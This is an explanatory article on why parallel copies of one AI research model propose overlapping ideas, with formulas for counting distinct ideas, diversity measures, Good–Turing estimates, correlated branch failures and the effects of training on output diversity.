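# Overlapping ideas among parallel copies of one AI model

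## Parallel AI researchers and the problem of overlap

Parallel AI research means running many sessions of one AI model at the same time, each with its own tools, code and experiments. Once a company has trained a model, each additional session requires only computing time, so the company can add AI researchers much faster than a laboratory can hire human ones. In September 2026, Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that around 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on the busiest internal platform of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

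Because these sessions run the same model, they tend to propose the same hypotheses and miss the same things. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Without the separate starting points that the experimenters normally gave them, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

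In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw something similar with a newer model. They asked four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 to turn a raw language model into a capable general one, using any public training data they chose. Within an hour, all four had built on the same collection of worked reasoning examples, which made up 76 to 87 percent of the public data in each copy's first mixture. This may have been a good choice, since the alternatives the copies tried later scored lower. But none of the experiments compared two data sources under otherwise equal conditions, so nobody knows how much, if at all, the early agreement hurt the results.

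### Copies and branches

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A copy, or instance, is one running session of the model, and all copies have the same weights. They can still differ by chance and in the text each one works from (its instructions, the files it has opened, and the results of its own experiments).

Chance enters one word at a time. The model takes in the text so far and assigns a score to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The program converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and starts again, a loop that *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) lays out for researchers new to the subject. A setting called temperature controls how much room chance gets. If token *i* has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

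$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) has a toy example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Putting those scores into the formula at three temperatures gives the following probabilities and the resulting chance that two copies pick different tokens.

| Temperature | First token | Second | Third | Fourth | Two copies differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
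| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% | 24% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% | 53% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% | 68% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so two copies with the same prompt would in principle write the same answer. At ordinary settings, their answers soon diverge because each token depends on the ones before it. The wording diverges first. For example, "Lower the learning rate along a cosine curve" and "use cosine decay for the step size" share almost no words but describe the same experiment.

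A branch is one line of research, from a hypothesis to its test, pursued in parallel with others. A copy can abandon one branch and open another, and several copies can end up on the same branch. In the campaign of Zhou and colleagues, any saved model could be the starting point for the next experiment, so branches split into new ones. Some later rejoined when a copy averaged the weights of models that other copies had trained.

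### Ten copies, four directions

Suppose a laboratory pays to run ten copies of a model and asks them how to make a small language model train faster. Six propose changing the same part of the training program, the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large each correction to the weights is as training goes on. Three of these six suggest a cosine-shaped decline, one a straight-line decline, one a longer steady phase before the decline, and one a higher peak. Two other copies suggest replacing the optimizer, the rule that turns measured errors into corrections, but they name different replacements. The ninth suggests a wider network with fewer layers, and the tenth suggests training on short passages first and longer ones later.

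The categories, at least, are realistic. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents improving the training of a small language model sorted themselves into architecture, schedule and optimizer teams.

Extra copies of an agent can add little. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents edit a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. They either gave one agent the whole budget or split it among four isolated agents. Over three runs, both arrangements averaged 0.980 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error on unseen text. Better solutions existed, since a team of four that shared its work and periodically restarted from its best program reached 0.961. Overlap may explain why four isolated agents did no better than one. But each also had only a quarter of the budget, and the shorter search may have cancelled the benefit of a wider one.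 On the three other tasks, four isolated agents did beat one, by 21 percent on a programming contest problem.

### Novelty, diversity, coverage and blind spots

Complaints that AI ideas are "all the same" run together several properties that can move independently.

Novelty is how much an idea differs from the existing literature, while idea diversity is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another. Cosine decay has been standard practice for years, so it would not be novel even if only one copy in a thousand proposed it. A set of novel ideas can still have low diversity, because a model can produce the same unusual idea many times. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, found high novelty and low diversity in the output of one system. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics and found only about 200 distinct ones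 per topic. Yet blinded expert reviewers rated the model's best ideas as more novel than those of human researchers.

Coverage is the share of a problem's worthwhile ideas that at least one branch proposes. If eight directions would speed up training in the invented case, and the copies' four directions are among them, coverage is one half. Laboratories care about coverage most, but it is also the hardest quantity to measure, because measuring it requires a list of worthwhile ideas that nobody has in advance. A very diverse set of ideas can still have low coverage if many of the different directions it includes don't work.

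Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured something close to each of the three. They generated 219,655 ideas with several scaffolds. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a search procedure. For each scaffold they computed how far apart its ideas were, how far the ideas were from the papers the agents started with, and what share of the following year's most frequent research keywords the ideas contained. Three of their five set-ups are enough to show that these measures do not always rise and fall together. The zero-shot set-up is a single request to the model with no further procedure.

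| Set-up | Spread among ideas | Distance from starting papers | Next-year keywords covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 | 25.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 | 23.4% |
| Zero-shot | 0.546 | 0.265 | 33.1% |

Of the five set-ups, Agent Laboratory moved furthest from its starting papers and had the least spread, though the zero-shot request had nearly as little. ResearchAgent had the most spread but covered the fewest keywords, while the plain request stayed closest to the starting papers and covered the most keywords. A scaffold that improves one of these measures therefore does not necessarily improve the others. Keywords are only a rough measure of coverage, since they reflect what people went on to study, whether or not it was worth studying.

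A shared blind spot is an idea no copy proposes, or an error every copy makes, because all of them have the same weights. Running more copies may well fill an ordinary gap in coverage, such as an optimizer that the first ten happened not to mention, but it will not remove a shared blind spot. The four agents of Zhou and colleagues probably had such a blind spot. They caught faults of format, length and difficulty in their training data but rarely checked whether the answers in it were correct. A single campaign with four copies cannot prove that a fifth would have made the same omission, but a fifth copy would have had no reason to behave differently. Some blind spots probably come from the training text. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that scientific papers leave out most failed experiments and most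 of the practical know-how of laboratories.

### What a repeat is worth

Any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up, a property economists call nonrivalry. If a laboratory discovers the same training schedule twice, the second discovery therefore takes as much work as the first but adds almost nothing. A second identical chair, by contrast, gives another person a place to sit. Trammell (2026) builds on this property to make a wider argument about the pace of research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

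One exception is replication, which means running an experiment again to find out whether its result was luck. A search that tries many candidates and keeps the top scorer favors those whose measurement happened to come out high. The agents of Zhou and colleagues noticed this in their own records and measured 23 of their best models again. For 19 of the 23, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The average drop was only 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, but near the end of that campaign the best models differed by about that much.

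A second attempt is also useful when the first may have failed because of faulty code, since the first result would then wrongly suggest that the idea does not work. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), agents running the reasoning models R1 and o3-mini struggled to reproduce known improvements to language-model training, even with detailed explanations of the exact code changes. Newer agents write better code. In the Athanor campaign, only 26 of the 500 jobs failed. However, that figure counts only jobs that broke down, and a job can run to the end with the idea implemented incorrectly.

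Suppose a copy implements a good idea correctly 60 percent of the time. One attempt fails 40 percent of the time, and two independent attempts both fail 16 percent of the time. But two copies of one model may make the same coding mistake, so their attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, and the real gain from a second attempt is smaller.

Both exceptions are arguments for planned repetition. The six schedule branches in the invented case make a poor replication because they differ in the shape, timing and height of the schedule all at once, and each runs independently. If one succeeds and another fails, nobody can tell whether the cause was the schedule, the code or luck. The branches are also a narrow search, since all six test schedules.

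### Measuring overlap

Most studies begin with embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of several hundred numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings receive vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two of them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To count repeats, researchers set a similarity threshold. Si and colleagues compared each idea with all earlier ones on the same topic and called it a duplicate if its similarity to any of them exceeded 0.8, a value they chose by reading pairs of ideas. The duplicate rate is the share of ideas counted as duplicates.

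The main weakness of embeddings is that they respond to topic and phrasing, while a research idea often depends on a detail. "Raise the learning rate early" and "lower the learning rate early" are opposite experiments in nearly identical words. The duplicate rate also depends on the threshold, so the same ideas yield different rates at 0.7 and 0.9. Tang and Yang avoid using a threshold by averaging the distance over all pairs of ideas, but the average doesn't show how many of the ideas are repeats.

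Another approach is to sort ideas into method families and look at how evenly they fill the categories, which later formulas turn into an effective number of directions. Here everything depends on the categories. Sorted by family, six of the ten invented proposals repeat an earlier one (five schedules and one optimizer). If only a second cosine schedule counts as a repeat, the number falls to two. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) contains a real instance. On a scale from 0 to 1, specially trained versions of a small model spread their ideas over seven research paradigms much more evenly than the original model did, at 0.943 against 0.738. When the researchers sorted by type of contribution instead, the gain was from 0.370 to 0.425. (The paper calls both figures "coverage", though they measure diversity in the sense used here.)

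The remaining option is to have a judge compare the proposals. A human expert can see that two differently worded proposals describe the same experiment, but experts are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Si and colleagues split their reviewers into two halves and found that the halves agreed on which ideas were best and worst 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best model judge they tried matched the human ratings 53.3 percent of the time. Those figures concern quality, and people may agree more often on whether two ideas are the same. Newer models are better judges in many fields, yet *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeatedly treated cosine learning-rate schedules, a standard technique, as a creative breakthrough. A judge with the same weights as the copies it assesses may also share their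 blind spots.

A laboratory deciding whether to pay for an eleventh copy therefore needs to know how much another copy can add when the first ten overlap, and where the overlap comes from. It also needs to know how common overlap is, both in generated ideas and in agents that run experiments, and whether more varied ideas lead to better results. Higher temperatures, different prompts, assigned starting directions, communication between copies and teams of different models might each reduce overlap, but with some drawbacks. The answers also matter for forecasts of AI progress, which often assume that research speeds up in proportion to the number of AI researchers.

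## How much a further branch adds when ideas overlap

Whether an eleventh copy is worth running depends on how likely it is to propose something the first ten did not. Suppose each copy draws one idea at random from a fixed list, where idea *i* has probability $p_i$. More obvious ideas have higher probabilities. Copies with the same weights and prompt all draw from the same list with the same probabilities.

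### Counting distinct ideas

A single draw misses idea *i* with probability $1 - p_i$. If the copies do not see each other's work, *n* draws all miss it with probability $(1 - p_i)^n$. The chance that at least one copy proposes it is 1 minus that, and adding up over the whole list gives the expected number of distinct ideas:

$$E[U_n] = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

The probability that the next draw produces an idea absent from all $n$ earlier draws is $\sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)^n$, where $p_i$ is the probability that a draw produces idea $i$.

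In an even case, each of 200 ideas has a 0.5 percent chance of coming up. In an uneven case, ten favorites have an 8 percent chance each, or 80 percent together, and the other 190 share the remaining 20 percent, or one chance in 950 each.

| Draws so far | Even: distinct ideas | Even: next draw is new | Uneven: distinct ideas | Uneven: next draw is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 95% | 7.6 | 55% |
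| 100 | 79 | 61% | 29 | 18% |
| 400 | 173 | 13% | 75 | 13% |

The eleventh copy has a 95 percent chance of adding a new idea in the even case and a 55 percent chance in the uneven one. No single exponent fits either column of distinct ideas exactly, including the λ that some forecasters apply to the number of parallel researchers.

At 400 draws, the chance of a new idea is the same for both lists. The even list has only 27 ideas left, but each is still fairly easy to draw, while the uneven list has 125 left that are each very hard to draw. A run of repeats therefore shows that new ideas have become rare among the draws, but it may be a poor guide to how many remain.

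Ecologists call the curve of distinct finds against total finds a species accumulation curve. *Getting It All from the Crowd* (2012) shows one for online workers asked to name US states. New names arrive quickly at first, then more slowly until the list reaches all 50.

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, used the curve in reverse, to estimate the size of the list from the number of repeats. They collected 1,368 ideas for products and businesses from five groups of students, most of whom contributed five ideas each without seeing anyone else's. If there are *T* ideas in all and each is equally likely, the expected number of distinct ideas is close to

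$$u(n) = T\left(1 - e^{-n/T}\right)$$

and anyone who knows *n* and *u* can solve for *T*. One group produced 311 ideas for classroom technology, of which 271 were distinct, so *T* comes to about 1,100. The other four groups worked on broader topics, and their estimates were all above 2,000.

Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, applied the same formula to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They generated about 1,200 ideas per run for products that college students might buy. With a plain request, they estimated that the model could produce about 3,700 distinct ideas. The estimate rose to about 4,700 when the prompt made the model list short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different, and only then describe the ideas.

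*T* is not evidence that GPT-4 had more ideas than the students, because it depends heavily on the rule for deciding which ideas are identical, and the two studies used different rules. Kornish and Ulrich relied on human raters, while Meincke and colleagues used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8. When Meincke and colleagues measured both in the same way, a pool of student ideas was more varied than GPT-4's answers to the plain request (average similarity of 0.243 against 0.377).

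The formula also underestimates the total when some ideas are much more popular than others. For the uneven list above, it estimates about 30 ideas after 100 draws and about 76 after 400, although the true total is 200. An estimate that keeps growing with more draws is a sign of this problem. Kornish and Ulrich tested their assumption by substituting observed frequencies, and their estimates rose by only 4 to 10 percent. But observed frequencies come from ideas that have already turned up, so they provide little information about a long tail of unseen ideas.

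GPT-4 produced some ideas much more often than others. In a sample of about 1,200 ideas from all the prompts that Meincke and colleagues tried, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each appeared 30 times. If the model had drawn evenly from 3,700 ideas, even the most frequent one would probably have appeared only three or four times.

### The effective number of directions

A laboratory often wants one number for how widely a team has spread its work. Shannon entropy provides it. If a share $p_i$ of the team works on direction *i*, the entropy in bits is

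$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when all the agents use the same method and highest when they divide evenly among the methods. Suppose nine agents choose among three methods and split 6, 2 and 1. The three methods contribute 0.39, 0.48 and 0.35 bits, for a total of 1.22. An even split would give 1.58 bits.

Researchers usually convert bits into an effective number, $2^H$, which is easier to picture. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) defines it as the number of types in an equally diverse collection where every type is equally common. Here it is $2^{1.22}$, or about 2.3, so the nine agents are as spread out as a team divided evenly among about 2.3 methods.

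The effective number belongs to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) gives the general formula, in which a parameter *q* controls how much weight the popular types receive:

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

At *q* = 0 the formula gives the number of types present. As *q* approaches 1 it becomes the effective number from Shannon entropy, and at *q* = 2 the most common types dominate the result. The table includes the invented laboratory whose ten copies spread over four directions.

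| Case | *q* = 0 | *q* = 1 | *q* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine agents split 6, 2, 1 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Ten copies split 6, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 ideas, even | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 ideas, uneven | 200 | 30 | 16 |

The last column is the average number of random pairs one has to draw until the two ideas in a pair match, as *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains. Two copies drawing from the uneven list would pick the same idea about once in 16 tries, compared with once in 200 for the even list.

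*Cousins of the Vendi Score* (2023) points out two weaknesses of Hill numbers. They require known frequencies, which a small team cannot supply. For instance, ten draws from the even list of 200 cannot give an effective number above ten. Hill numbers also treat any two types as completely different, even two similar learning-rate schedules.

### Estimating the chance of a new idea

Neither the distinct-ideas formula nor entropy tells a laboratory when to stop, because in practice nobody knows the probabilities. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way around this during the Second World War, while working on German Enigma ciphers. Their estimate of the chance that the next draw is new needs only the number of ideas that have appeared exactly once, $f_1$:

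$$\text{chance that the next draw is new} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The estimate $f_1/n$ works because its expected value is close to the average chance that the next draw gives a new idea. Idea $i$ appears exactly once in *n* draws with probability $n p_i (1 - p_i)^{n-1}$, so the expected value of $f_1/n$ is $\sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)^{n-1}$. The true chance of a new idea is, on average, $\sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)^n$. The exponents differ by one, which makes the estimate slightly too high on average. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this excess shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

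In the invented laboratory, two of the four directions, the wider network and the change in passage length, came up only once among the ten copies. The eleventh copy therefore has an estimated 2 in 10, or 20 percent, chance of proposing a new direction. If the laboratory counts specific proposals instead, seven came up only once and only the cosine schedule was repeated, so the estimated chance of a new proposal is 70 percent. Like the duplicate rate, the estimate depends on what counts as a repeat.

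Given the cost of a branch and the value of a new idea, the estimate can show when to stop adding branches. Suppose a further branch costs $100 and a new idea is worth $400 on average. Another branch is then worth running as long as the chance of a new idea is above 25 percent. That chance falls below 25 percent after 277 draws on the even list of 200, and after only 32 on the uneven list.

With ten copies, though, the estimate is little more than a guess. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an upper bound of $e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$ on the probability that the true chance exceeds its average by ε or more, where n is the number of draws. For an excess of ten percentage points, the bound is 90 percent at ten draws, which rules out almost nothing, and 2 percent at 400.

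The estimate also covers all unseen ideas together, not any particular one. For a single idea, *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) describes the rule of three, which says that an idea absent from *n* draws may still have a probability of up to about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. After 100 draws that limit is 3 percent. After ten draws the exact limit is 26 percent, so an idea that one copy in four would propose could still be missing from the first ten answers, and its absence is only weak evidence that the copies share a blind spot.

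### When branches fail together

A laboratory that wants a working solution cares more about whether any branch succeeds than about the number of ideas. If ten independent branches each have a 10 percent chance of success, the probability that all ten fail is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent, so at least one succeeds about 65 percent of the time.

Branches run by copies of one model are unlikely to be independent in this way, because the same problems are easy or hard for every copy. One can describe this by giving each problem its own chance of success, *q*, which is the same for every copy but unknown to the laboratory. Statisticians often let *q* follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, *a* and *b*. The number of successes then follows a beta-binomial distribution. The average of *q* is $a/(a+b)$, and the correlation between the results of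 any two branches is $1/(a+b+1)$.

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, the average is still 10 percent and the correlation is 0.5. About 62 percent of problems then have a success chance below 1 percent, while 8 percent have one above half. Each failure makes it more likely that the problem is one of the hard ones. The first branch has a 10 percent chance, but if it fails, the second has only 5 percent. If that fails too, the third has 3.3 percent, and after nine failures the tenth has 1 percent. Multiplying the chances of failure and subtracting from 1 gives

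$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - \prod_{j=0}^{n-1} \frac{b+j}{a+b+j}$$

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses a product of this form, updated with the results of earlier attempts, to predict how often language models solve a set of 57 problems. For the values above, the product gives these results:

| Branches | Independent | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
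| 100 | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 53% |

Ten correlated branches succeed about as often as three independent ones. An eleventh raises the success rate by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if the branches were independent. Even a thousand correlated branches succeed less often than ten independent ones, and it would take about 19,000 to match those ten.

The correlation of 0.5 is an example, not a measurement of research agents. At a correlation of 0.1, at least one of ten branches succeeds 52 percent of the time. Still, with any correlation above zero, putting the average success rate into the formula for independent attempts gives too optimistic a result. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) makes this point about language models' repeated attempts at the same question, where the formula can overstate how often at least one attempt succeeds.

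This pattern appears in real data. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated attempts by Pythia models, a family of small language models, at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that all attempts fail shrank exponentially, as it should when attempts are independent. Averaged over all problems, this chance shrank much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because some problems had a tiny chance of success. After many attempts, the easier problems have all been solved at least once, and almost all the remaining failures come from the hardest ones.

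Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that the exponent depends only on how many problems have a success rate near zero. For a beta distribution, the exponent equals *a*. In the example with *a* = 0.1, doubling the number of branches multiplies the remaining chance of failure by $2^{-0.1}$, which removes only about 7 percent of it. The Pythia models are old and weak by current standards, and a stronger model would solve many of those problems right away. But its copies would meet the same difficulty on problems that are hard for it.

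### Ideas that stay out of reach

An idea with probability *p* needs about 0.69/*p* draws for an even chance of appearing at least once. That is 14 draws at 5 percent, about 690 at 0.1 percent, and about 690,000 at one in a million. An idea with a probability of exactly zero will never appear. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but no laboratory can run enough draws to tell one in a trillion from zero.

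A beta distribution leaves out this limit because it implies that enough attempts will eventually solve every problem. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) fits beta distributions to the results of several models on programming and mathematics tasks. To account for the limit, it multiplies the whole curve by a constant, the highest success rate the model can ever reach. For parallel research, a ceiling below 100 percent would correspond to blind spots that the copies share.

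Changing the probabilities can add far more ideas than drawing again. Suppose the laboratory has found 29 ideas in 100 draws from the uneven list. Another 100 draws from the same list would add about 17. If the laboratory instead tells the copies to avoid the ten favorites, and the other 190 ideas become equally likely, the second 100 draws would add about 70. Reaching the same total without the new instruction would take about 600 draws in all. Real instructions will not spread the probability so evenly, but even an imperfect one could add more ideas than hundreds of extra copies.

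*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a procedure for choosing among several sources of ideas, which here could be several prompts or several models. After each draw, the procedure applies the Good–Turing estimate to every source separately and uses the results to choose the next source. It counts only items of interest, so a source gains no advantage by producing new but worthless suggestions. The laboratory must therefore be able to recognize worthwhile ideas.

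### When copies see each other's ideas

All of these formulas require independent draws. Kornish and Ulrich use the word narrowly, so people with the same training still count as independent if they don't see each other's ideas. By that definition, isolated copies of one model are independent too. Their shared weights determine how likely each idea is, and the formulas already account for those probabilities.

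Once agents communicate, the probabilities change with every message. A copy that sees a list of earlier ideas can avoid them or produce variations on them. Some of the best-known counts of repeats come from experiments that used such lists. Meincke and colleagues kept all earlier ideas in the conversation during their long runs, and Si and colleagues showed their model the titles of earlier ideas and asked it not to repeat them. The totals from each experiment apply to its own procedure, and copies working in isolation might do better or worse.

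The distinct-ideas formula is still a useful baseline when agents communicate. If they produce more distinct ideas than independent draws would, they are avoiding each other's work, and if they produce fewer, they are converging. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) makes this comparison for vocabulary. After 500 rounds of conversation, language models had used 3,572 different words on average, compared with 3,382 expected from independent draws of words at the same overall frequencies. The study still found a collapse in meaning, so a word count can miss the kind of overlap that matters for research.

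### Breadth against average quality

A wider spread of ideas is useful only if enough of them are good. If 20 of the 200 ideas are worthwhile, the expected number of worthwhile ideas found is the same sum as before, taken over only those 20. Dividing that number by 20 gives the coverage, which is the expected share of worthwhile ideas found.

If all ten favorites on the uneven list are worthwhile, copies using that list find 11 worthwhile ideas in 100 draws, while copies using the even list find only 8. The uneven list stays ahead until about 175 draws, but by 400 draws the even list has produced 17 worthwhile ideas and the uneven list 13. If none of the favorites is worthwhile, the uneven list yields only 2 worthwhile ideas in 100 draws. A narrow model that favors worthwhile ideas is therefore the better choice for a small team of copies, while a very large team can benefit from breadth.

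Popular ideas may tend to be good. Kornish and Ulrich had other students rate each idea and compared the ratings with the number of similar ideas in the same group. Ideas with more similar ones in the group received significantly higher ratings in five of ten tests, and the more unusual ideas did not do better in any. However, the relationship was weak, and these were product ideas, for which popularity may indicate a common need. A popular research idea has no such advantage if someone has already tested it.

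Often only the best idea matters. Meincke and colleagues list three things that improve it: more ideas, higher average quality and greater variation in quality. If quality follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *m* distinct ideas has an expected quality of

$$\mu + \sigma c_m$$

where $c_m$ is about 1.5 for ten ideas, 2.0 for 30 and 2.5 for 100. Because $c_m$ grows so slowly, repeats cost less here than the raw counts suggest. A hundred draws from the uneven list give 29 distinct ideas, and if popularity has nothing to do with quality, the best of them is only about half a standard deviation worse than the best of a hundred.

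The same formula can help decide when to ask for more varied ideas. Suppose a normal prompt produces ideas with an average quality of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, while a prompt asking for unusual ideas lowers the average to 5 and raises the standard deviation to 1.5. With ten distinct ideas, the expected quality of the best one is 7.5 for the normal prompt and 7.3 for the unusual one. With 100 distinct ideas, the unusual prompt does better, at 8.8 against 8.5.

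This advantage depends on the laboratory being able to identify the best idea. Testing research ideas takes money and computing time, and early judgments of quality are unreliable. A laboratory that can test only one idea and must choose it blindly can expect only average quality, however much the ideas vary, so it should use the normal prompt.

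## Why copies of one model propose the same things

The formulas above take the probability of each idea as given. Training sets those probabilities in several stages, most of which tend to make them more uneven. The laboratory can narrow the results further by giving every copy the same instructions and papers and, often, having each copy pick its best idea by the same standard.

### Pretraining

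In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text by giving high probability to whatever usually comes next. This makes it much more likely to propose a method that thousands of papers recommend than one that appears in two. Every copy has the same probabilities, which reflect how often people write about an idea rather than how good it is.

Sampling from a base model, which has had no training after pretraining, shows the effect of pretraining alone. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled from the 7-billion-weight base version of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish it at every stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from arithmetic to story writing, and measured variety with the Vendi score, an effective number that treats similar answers as partly the same.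 The 16 answers were as varied as about 3.4 completely different ones on average, and 6.9 on story writing.

Some of this overlap is harmless, since 16 correct solutions to an arithmetic problem should agree. The temperature was also 0.6, below the 1.0 that the developers recommend for the base model. The result is good evidence that copies overlap before any later training, but it does not prove that frequent ideas in the training text cause the overlap. To test that, researchers would have to change how often an idea appears in the text and retrain the model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes work by Hamilton and Mimno that comes close to this for a later stage of training. They traced one story cliché, a lighthouse and a character named Elias, to 3,053 stories in an open model's training data.

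### Fine-tuning and preference training

After pretraining, developers teach the model to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates example answers, often written by another model. In preference training, people or models compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the preferred kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to predict these preferences, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

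Karouzos and colleagues measured the spread of answers after each training stage in three versions of Olmo 3. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The changes are percentages of the base model's spread.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Spread left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
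| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct both lost most of their diversity in supervised fine-tuning, but Think lost far more than Instruct at that stage and far less in DPO. Think's fine-tuning examples came from only two teacher models, and Instruct's came from a wider range. Instruct's training started from the fine-tuned Think model, and the wider range of examples restored a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity, which left more for DPO to remove.

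The training examples may therefore matter as much as the training method. This could explain why Liu, in work that *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites, found that supervised fine-tuning preserves diversity and DPO reduces it. A loss of diversity is not certain, however. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models give more varied answers than the data they should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

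The loss of variety is easy to overlook because it affects meaning more than wording. On story prompts, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the spread in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A model judge preferred the trained model's stories more than 97 percent of the time.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. About 83 percent of the decline in variety remained on a test of following instructions, 57 to 64 percent on mathematics, 38 percent on one programming test and less than 10 percent on another. It is unclear which figure applies best to research, because nobody can sort research ideas into correct and incorrect in advance.

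Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined research proposals directly in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Proposals from models with more training toward human preferences were less varied and not correspondingly better. But the models also differed in design, so this comparison is weaker evidence that the training reduced variety than the comparison between stages of Olmo 3. The Olmo results come from one family of small models, and developers of the largest commercial models generally do not release the intermediate stages needed for a similar test.

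### Typicality bias

Preference training can narrow a model's answers even when many answers are equally good. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces this to typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text. Psychologists have found that people like what they have seen before and tend to judge statements as truer when they are easy to process. So when two answers are equally useful, raters tend to favor the more conventional one.

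The argument starts by splitting the reward that a model learns from ratings into two parts. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the base model's probability of the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. Leaving out a noise term that later cancels, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. RLHF looks for answers with high reward but adds a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best trade-off is a standard result, in which each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Inserting the biased reward gives

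$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so only the exponent γ changes their relative probabilities. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which favors the answers that were already likely. This is like lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

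In the previous section's uneven list, ten favorites shared 80 percent of the probability, and each of the other 190 ideas had a 1 in 950 chance. If α equals β, then γ is 2, the favorites' share rises to 99.7 percent, and the chance of each other idea falls to about 1 in 58,000. A hundred draws would then produce about 10 distinct ideas instead of 29, even if all 200 were equally good.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether α is above zero using HelpSteer, a set of answers that people rated for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs with equal correctness, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. An answer clearly more typical than its rival (one standard deviation above the average difference) was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than an answer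 clearly less typical than its rival (one standard deviation below).

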